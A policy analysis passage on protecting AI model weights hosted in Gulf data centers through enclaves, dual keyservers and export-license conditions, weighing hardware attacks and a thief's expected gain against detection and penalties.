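An enclave protects whoever controls the keys and the list of approved programs, so two parties can use the same enclave to protect themselves from each other. For example, an Emirati finance ministry could have an American model analyze its emergency budget plans on a server that G42 runs. The model's developer would keep its master key in Virginia, and the ministry would keep its own in Abu Dhabi.

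First, both sides agree on a program that loads the weights, reads the ministry's documents, runs the model, encrypts the answers for the ministry and erases its working data. Each side inspects the code, or hires an auditor to do so, and records the program's measurement.

When the server starts, it sends its attestation report to both keyservers instead of one. Each checks the report separately and sends back its own data key, encrypted for the enclave. The program can produce an answer only after both keys arrive:

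programs that can run = programs on the laboratory's list ∩ programs on the ministry's list

The symbol ∩ means that a program must be on both lists, so either side can stop a program by removing it from its own list, and neither can add one alone.

The program must also verify who it is communicating with. Otherwise G42 could start the approved program, have it collect the weights key from the laboratory, and query the model while posing as the ministry. The developers can prevent this by writing both keyservers' public keys into the program, so that changing either key changes the measurement.

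| Party | Weights | Ministry's documents and answers | What it can still learn or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Has them already | Cannot read them | Counts restarts and any usage the program reports; can withhold its key |
| Ministry | Cannot read them | Has them already | Could train an imitation on the model's answers; can withhold its key |
| G42 | Ciphertext, unless it breaks the enclave | Ciphertext, unless it breaks the enclave | Sees timing, traffic and power use; can switch the server off |
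| American court with an order to the laboratory | Can reach the laboratory's copy | Laboratory has nothing to hand over | Can obtain usage records |

The 2025 memory-bus attacks require physical access to the server, so they weaken the protection of the model weights more than the protection of the ministry's data. G42 has that access, and the Emirati government might use it to steal the weights. The ministry has less to fear from G42, which answers to the same state, and worries mainly about the Americans, who are not in the building. If Microsoft ran the site, its staff would have physical access, and the ministry would have more reason to worry about an American order to open a server.

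The ministry would still need its own list of approved processors, in case an American agency forged a report with a signing key from a similar server elsewhere.

### Where the two sides collide

Updates would cause the most frequent disputes. If the laboratory finds a flaw, it will want to replace the program within hours, but the ministry's auditors may need weeks to inspect the new version. If the laboratory removes the old version from its list immediately, the service stops. The two sides could agree on an emergency review period, but the shorter it is, the less chance the auditors have of finding code that leaks documents.

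If the program contains a fingerprint of the model's weights, the ministry must approve every new model. If it doesn't, the laboratory can replace the model without changing the measurement, and the ministry might not notice that it is now getting answers from a weaker or altered model.

Laboratories also watch for dangerous uses of their models, which normally involves reading some prompts. The ministry would refuse that. A classifier inside the enclave could block dangerous requests and send the laboratory only a warning, but even a one-bit warning per request could carry information out. At 100,000 requests a day, a malicious program could use the warnings to send:

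100,000 bits ÷ 8 = 12,500 bytes a day

That is about 2,000 words of a budget plan. A daily total of blocked requests would contain far less information, but the laboratory would also learn less from it about a real attempt at misuse.

Legal orders are easier to handle. An American court could order the laboratory to hand over the ministry's documents, but the laboratory would not have them. The court could perhaps order the laboratory to write a program that collects them, even secretly. But the new program would have a different measurement, so the ministry's keyserver would reject it until the ministry approved it. An Emirati order to G42 for the weights would similarly yield only ciphertext, as long as the enclave was not breached.

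The laboratory could still shut the service off by withholding its key, whether by choice or on Washington's orders. The ministry would lose the model but keep its documents, which it could decrypt with its own key and use with another model. It could prepare by approving a second program that runs a model with published weights. The UAE already has experience with such models, since an Emirati university worked with G42 and the American company Cerebras to build K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen.

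### What the chip maker could still do

AMD's *LEAP 2026 advancing AI across the Middle East* describes a collaboration with Core42 on confidential computing. The ministry and the laboratory both trust certificates from the same few companies, Intel or AMD for the processor and Nvidia for the GPU. A chip maker that turned against the ministry could certify a key that doesn't belong to a real chip, or sign firmware that copies the enclave's memory. Either attack could defeat the ministry's checks without the laboratory's help.

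Washington would need legal authority to order a company to forge certificates or alter firmware. The CLOUD Act covers data a provider controls and does not clearly let a court demand either. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write and sign software that would help unlock an iPhone, then dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. American courts have therefore not settled how far such orders can go.

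The ministry could record each server's signing key on delivery and reject any other. This would stop a fake server with a newly certified key, but some signing keys change when the firmware does, so the ministry would have to update its records and decide again whether to trust the vendor. Delaying updates would give the ministry time to investigate but leave known flaws unpatched. The chip maker could also stop issuing updates or revoke a machine's certificates, after which a strict keyserver would not release keys to that machine.

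The ministry has few alternatives to American chips. EnterpriseAM noted that the UAE depends on Nvidia for almost all of its access to advanced chips and that AMD's chips need the same American approvals. Keeping its own keys protects the ministry's records from the laboratory and the cloud provider, but not reliably from Washington acting through the hardware's maker.

### Whether any deal combines the two

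No publicly described Gulf deal combines American-held keys for model weights with host-held keys for data. Microsoft comes closest in the UAE, where it offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Core42 offers customer-managed keys on Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft runs those data centers, and neither Microsoft nor Core42 has described a system in which the AI lab and the customer each release a key to one program that both have approved.

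Saudi Arabia may be the easier place to try such an arrangement. Humain still needs a license for each chip purchase, so BIS could require the laboratory's half. CNTXT already operates external keys for Google's customers in the kingdom, and its experience could help a Saudi ministry run the other half.

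## Raising an attacker's cost or giving assurance: the cases compared

A laboratory and a ministry can each withhold a key from a server in Abu Dhabi, but neither can stop G42's technicians from opening the machine. Some people who favor enclaves claim only that they make theft slower, more expensive and easier to detect. Others claim that enclaves provide security assurance, meaning justified confidence that a named attacker will fail, so the US government can rely on the weights staying secret in the host's building. If that were true, a laboratory could send its best model to a host the US government distrusts, which the first claim wouldn't justify.

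### Who makes each claim

*American AI Exports Program Comments* (Jang, 2025) makes the clearest public case for assurance. Jang, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told the Commerce Department that confidential computing in the GPU can protect frontier weights abroad "even when local operators or state actors have physical or administrative access". She recommended that Commerce consider this feature when it evaluates export packages. Her comment, submitted six weeks after researchers published the TEE.fail attack, does not mention that attack.

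On her blog, which she writes as elsiejang1, she was more careful. She pointed out that RAND's fourth security level requires protection against physical attacks, which RAND found GPUs lacked, and wrote that having the feature "is not the same as robust security for high-stakes deployments". She wants policymakers to ask how much vendors spend on bug bounties and outside audits. That would help with software flaws, but Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their security promises, so an auditor who accepted their terms would never test an attack that uses a probe on the memory slots.

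Vendors also tend to make the stronger claim. Asad and Grunseid, whose benchmarks measured speed and not security, list "someone with physical access" among the people who can read an unprotected model, and say confidential computing "closes this gap". In September 2026 OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that keeps weights encrypted until a machine proves that it meets the model builder's conditions. OPAQUE executive Imran Siddique said it "protects the model from the customer", according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). But OPAQUE also refers users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

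The cryptographer Bruce Schneier rejected the vendors' defense that the 2025 attacks need physical access, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied with the cost argument. He wrote that enclaves mainly protect data from malicious code on the same system and prove what software is running. He sees them as one layer among several because full physical protection would need the tamper-resistant parts found in hardware security modules.

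Stubbs's account fits how chip makers built these products. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes enclaves as designed to resist software attacks and increasingly trading physical resistance for very low overhead. It concludes that the place where an enclave runs needs its own evaluation, separate from the attestation report. The TEE.fail experiment shows why, because its forged Intel report received Intel's highest trust rating despite containing nonsensical measurements, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

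Some critics of confidential computing accept that it can raise an attacker's cost. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports knowing of no general-purpose enclave that can withstand a $10,000 physical attack, but argues that chip makers can raise that figure significantly and make tampering visible. *CloakLM* warns that someone who probes a GPU's memory could recover the model weights even in confidential mode. It proposes splitting and shuffling the weights in memory, so that a thief who copies the memory has to do more work to get the model running.

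The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a research setting. That is only mildly reassuring, because a copied key would be hard to notice.

### The thief's calculation

A thief who weighs the odds can estimate what an attempt is worth:

expected gain = p·V − C − q·L

Here p is the chance that the theft succeeds, V is the value of the weights to the thief, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of discovery, and L is what the thief loses if discovered. Assurance means that p is close to zero for a named attacker, however much the weights are worth. The cost argument depends on the whole sum, which can be negative even if p is high. The sum can also turn positive with no change in the hardware if V rises or L falls.

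The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of these chances. Suppose a buyer would pay a technician $5 million, and the technician regards prison as a $5 million loss. Suppose also that the weights are worth $1 billion to the host state. That is more than the $78 million training cost Jang cites for GPT-4, because newer models cost more to train and a stolen copy would also free the state from depending on Washington.

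The state would lose its chip supply. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) put the expected cost of the Abu Dhabi campus at more than $30 billion. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the first large license for American operators in the UAE covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of GPUs. Installed chips would keep running after a cutoff, so the table uses an assumed loss of $10 billion, about a third of the campus's expected cost.

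| Attacker | Protections | p | C | q | L | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Ordinary server, ordinary guards | 50% | $10,000 | 30% | $5 million | +$0.99 million |
| Technician | Ordinary server, strict guards | 20% | $10,000 | 60% | $5 million | −$2.01 million |
| Technician | Enclave, ordinary guards | 20% | $100,000 | 40% | $5 million | −$1.10 million |
| Technician | Enclave, strict guards | 5% | $100,000 | 70% | $5 million | −$3.35 million |
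| Host state | Ordinary server | 95% | $1 million | 2% | $10 billion | +$749 million |
| Host state | Enclave, host's own guards | 80% | $20 million | 5% | $10 billion | +$280 million |
| Host state | Enclave, American staff, signed chip list | 30% | $50 million | 25% | $10 billion | −$2,250 million |
| Host state | Enclave, host's own guards, weak threat to chip supply | 80% | $20 million | 5% | $1 billion | +$730 million |

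Either strict guards or an enclave is enough to deter the technician. He has few chances to try, and the people who watch him have a different employer. He would lose nothing personally if G42's chip supply were cut off, but that threat gives his employer a strong reason to catch him.

The host state is harder to deter. In this example, the enclave reduces its gain by $469 million:

- $150 million because the attack is less likely to succeed
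- $19 million because it costs more
- $300 million because someone is more likely to notice

The attack becomes easier to detect because it requires a restart visible to the keyserver and more people who know about it. The price of the equipment hardly matters. With the other numbers fixed, the attack would have to cost more than $300 million for cost alone to deter the state. If chip makers raised the cost of breaking an enclave from $10,000 to $10 million, the state's gain would fall by only about $10 million.

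The chance of discovery at which the state breaks even is more informative:

(0.8 × $1,000 million − $20 million) ÷ $10,000 million = 7.8 percent

If Washington could convince Abu Dhabi that it would detect one theft in ten, stealing an ordinary commercial model would no longer be worthwhile. But if the weights were worth $10 billion to the state, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 80 percent, which no inspection plan could plausibly achieve. So the cost argument is reasonable for an ordinary commercial model but weak for one that a state would regard as a strategic weapon.

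The last row of the table matters because the U.S. government has been changing L. Under the July 2026 rule, G42 can buy advanced chips without a license until April 6, 2027, as EnterpriseAM reported, so BIS has no routine license to withhold if the company breaks its promises before then. The November rule may restore some of that threat because, according to WilmerHale, it lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a license to export specified items to certain persons or destinations. If BIS could use that power over G42's chips, it could require a license before April.

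A threat also works only if the host keeps getting chips when it behaves well. The National reported that in November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers overseas. A host that expects to lose its American tenants anyway has less to lose by stealing from them.

If relations broke down completely, L would fall to nearly zero and the American staff would probably be gone, so only p and C would still restrain the state. This is the strongest reason to want even imperfect enclaves. If servers had to check in every few hours to keep their keys, the state would have only those few hours to extract the weights from a running machine.

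A thief has to use a stolen model to benefit from it, which the calculation leaves out. If the model answers questions from the public, its style or mistakes might reveal the theft. An intelligence agency could keep its copy hidden, so the uses that most worry US officials are also the hardest to detect.

### The cases side by side

The table sets the main rules, products and proposals beside the three-part condition, as they stood in early December 2026.

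| Case | What it protects | From whom | Who verifies | Who holds the keys | On failure | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework's security annex | Weights and chips | Outside thieves, Chinese agents | Accredited assessor, yearly | Unspecified | Host could lose its approved status | No; BIS rescinded it in November 2026 |
| G42's Regulated Technology Environment | Chips | Chinese buyers and customers | G42, under its agreement with Microsoft | Unpublished | Microsoft has a contract claim; BIS may refuse renewal | Yes, by G42's choice |
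| Saudi chip licenses | Unpublished | Unpublished | BIS | Unpublished | BIS can refuse the next license | Yes |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Chips | Unapproved buyers | BIS | No keys involved | Approval can lapse | Yes; G42's approval ends April 6, 2027 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Computing power | Companies from China and other restricted countries | Exporters, through the data center's customer checks | No keys involved | New chips need a license | Yes |
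| Chip Security Act | Chips | Smugglers | Commerce Department | No keys involved | Chips keep working | No; Congress has yet to vote |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Chips | Smugglers | Nvidia | No keys involved | No announced penalty | Announced without a start date |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper | Weights and prompts | Whoever controls the machines outside the enclave | Model owner | Model owner, preferably | No key for unapproved software | No; a published design |
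| Weight Custody Manifest | Weights | Whoever runs the hardware | A key broker, on the builder's terms | The key broker | No key; access can end later | Developer preview |
| Customer-held keys in the Gulf | Customers' data | American cloud companies and courts | Customer or local operator | Customer or local operator | Customer withholds the key | On sale |
| Saudi data embassies | Foreign systems and data | Saudi authorities | The foreign state | Unspecified | Saudi Arabia can revoke approval | Draft law |
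| Three-part condition | Weights | Host operator and host state | American verifier | American keyserver | No key at the next restart; a stolen copy stays stolen | No |

Current American rules protect chips and computing power from China. OPAQUE's design and the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper come closest to the three-part condition. Both treat whoever runs the machines as a possible thief, but they depend on the same vulnerable hardware.

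RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a quite different design that aims for real assurance. Its purpose-built sites are meant to protect finished models from the most capable states, using strict partitions, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND thinks such sites are possible with proven technology. Because they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A Riyadh hospital might accept fixed software, but restricting physical access is harder if the building's owner is the suspected thief, so Americans would have to control the site.

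### What the license would have to specify

A license that requires more than "use confidential computing" would have to define the attacker as a host operator that controls the operating system, has physical access and a year to prepare, and gets help from its government. Any team that tests sample servers should have the same advantages. BIS should ask the team how often its attacks succeeded and whether the keyserver detected them, because these results give estimates of p and q and matter much more than how much the team spent.

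The license should also cover spare servers. A state that had to practice on servers in use would risk discovery every time. If each attempt carried a 1 percent chance, the chance over 20 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent

That is well past the 7.8 percent break-even point. With a few spare servers, the state could practice without risk. The license could require American staff to store the spares and return failed units to the United States.

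Attestation reports must be fresh and must come from processors on a list signed in the United States. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a flaw that the security firm Trail of Bits found in Meta's private AI service. The reports didn't include a new random number from the person checking them, so an attacker who had extracted a key could have reused an old report indefinitely. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

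Attestation reports don't show what someone has attached to a server. For its own private cloud, Apple takes X-ray and optical images of each circuit board during manufacturing, compares them with reference images, and repeats the process on a sample of boards after installation. A laboratory could do the same for servers going to the Gulf if its own staff chose the sample and ran the scanner. This would catch a device left in place, though probably not one a technician had already removed.

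BIS would have to say who does the checking. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examined checks that could start within about a year and identified BIS, exporters and accredited outside auditors as possible verifiers. Those checks cover where chips are, who uses them and whether the use is prohibited, but not whether a host can read a customer's weights. The laboratory would be best placed to verify that, with BIS or an accredited auditor reviewing the records.

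OPAQUE's standard could give the laboratory a common format for its conditions, but the license would also need a separate test on the machines in Abu Dhabi. The standard's public test suite runs 91 checks on synthetic evidence and skips cryptographic verification of the GPU, Help Net Security reported, so a perfect score shows only that the software's logic works.

Finally, BIS would need a response to suspicious events that fall short of proof. Under the November rule, according to Holland & Knight, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data center won't or can't provide enough information about its customers. A Gulf license could similarly presume a breach if a server went missing or restarted without explanation, and let the host rebut the presumption with records. BIS would have to set a threshold that allows for ordinary hardware failures. The presumption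 would raise the expected penalty without requiring American intelligence to catch anyone running a stolen model.

### Whether the condition would make things worse

The best argument against having the condition at all is that it would create false confidence. Officials who see a valid signature and an American keyserver might approve a site they would otherwise have refused. Laboratories might also send newer models, and negotiators might drop American staff or ownership terms that the enclaves seem to make unnecessary.

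Gloria Z (2026) describes a version of this danger in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post she wrote for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post is broadly favorable to enclaves, but she worries about security officials "treating them like a panacea for all trust problems". She thinks the biggest difficulty is auditing the hardware, since buyers can't easily confirm that a chip does what its maker claims.

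A small example shows how a useful protection could increase the danger. Suppose that enclaves cut the chance of theft from 10 percent to 4 percent, but that the laboratory responds by sending a model whose theft would do three times as much damage:

without enclaves: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10
with enclaves: 0.04 × 3 = 0.12

The expected damage rises by a fifth. There is no evidence yet that enclaves have led anyone to host a riskier model in the Gulf, but Jang recommended them to Commerce for "the highest-risk deployments". Hosts also have a commercial reason to encourage confidence. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead told The National that the UAE's advantage could lie in data centers "which proved to be extremely safe".

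Supporters of the condition can reply that imperfect protection is better than none if models will be hosted in G42's buildings anyway. Washington has already allowed this risky hosting, because no published rule stops American laboratories from placing models there without enclaves. IAPS judged that AI data centers were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers and that those outside the West would be especially vulnerable.

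This reply is persuasive for the UAE but weaker for Saudi Arabia, where Humain still needs a license for each purchase. If a promise to use enclaves led to the approval of a license that would otherwise have been refused, the condition would have caused the hosting it was meant to make safer.

Washington could avoid most of the problem by deciding whether to accept a site, and which models could run there, as if the enclaves did not exist, and then requiring them anyway. Under that rule, enclaves could only reduce the risk, but the host would get little in return for accepting them. BIS could offer the host a longer approval or more chips, neither of which would expose any American weights. It should not offer access to newer models, because that would increase what a thief could take.
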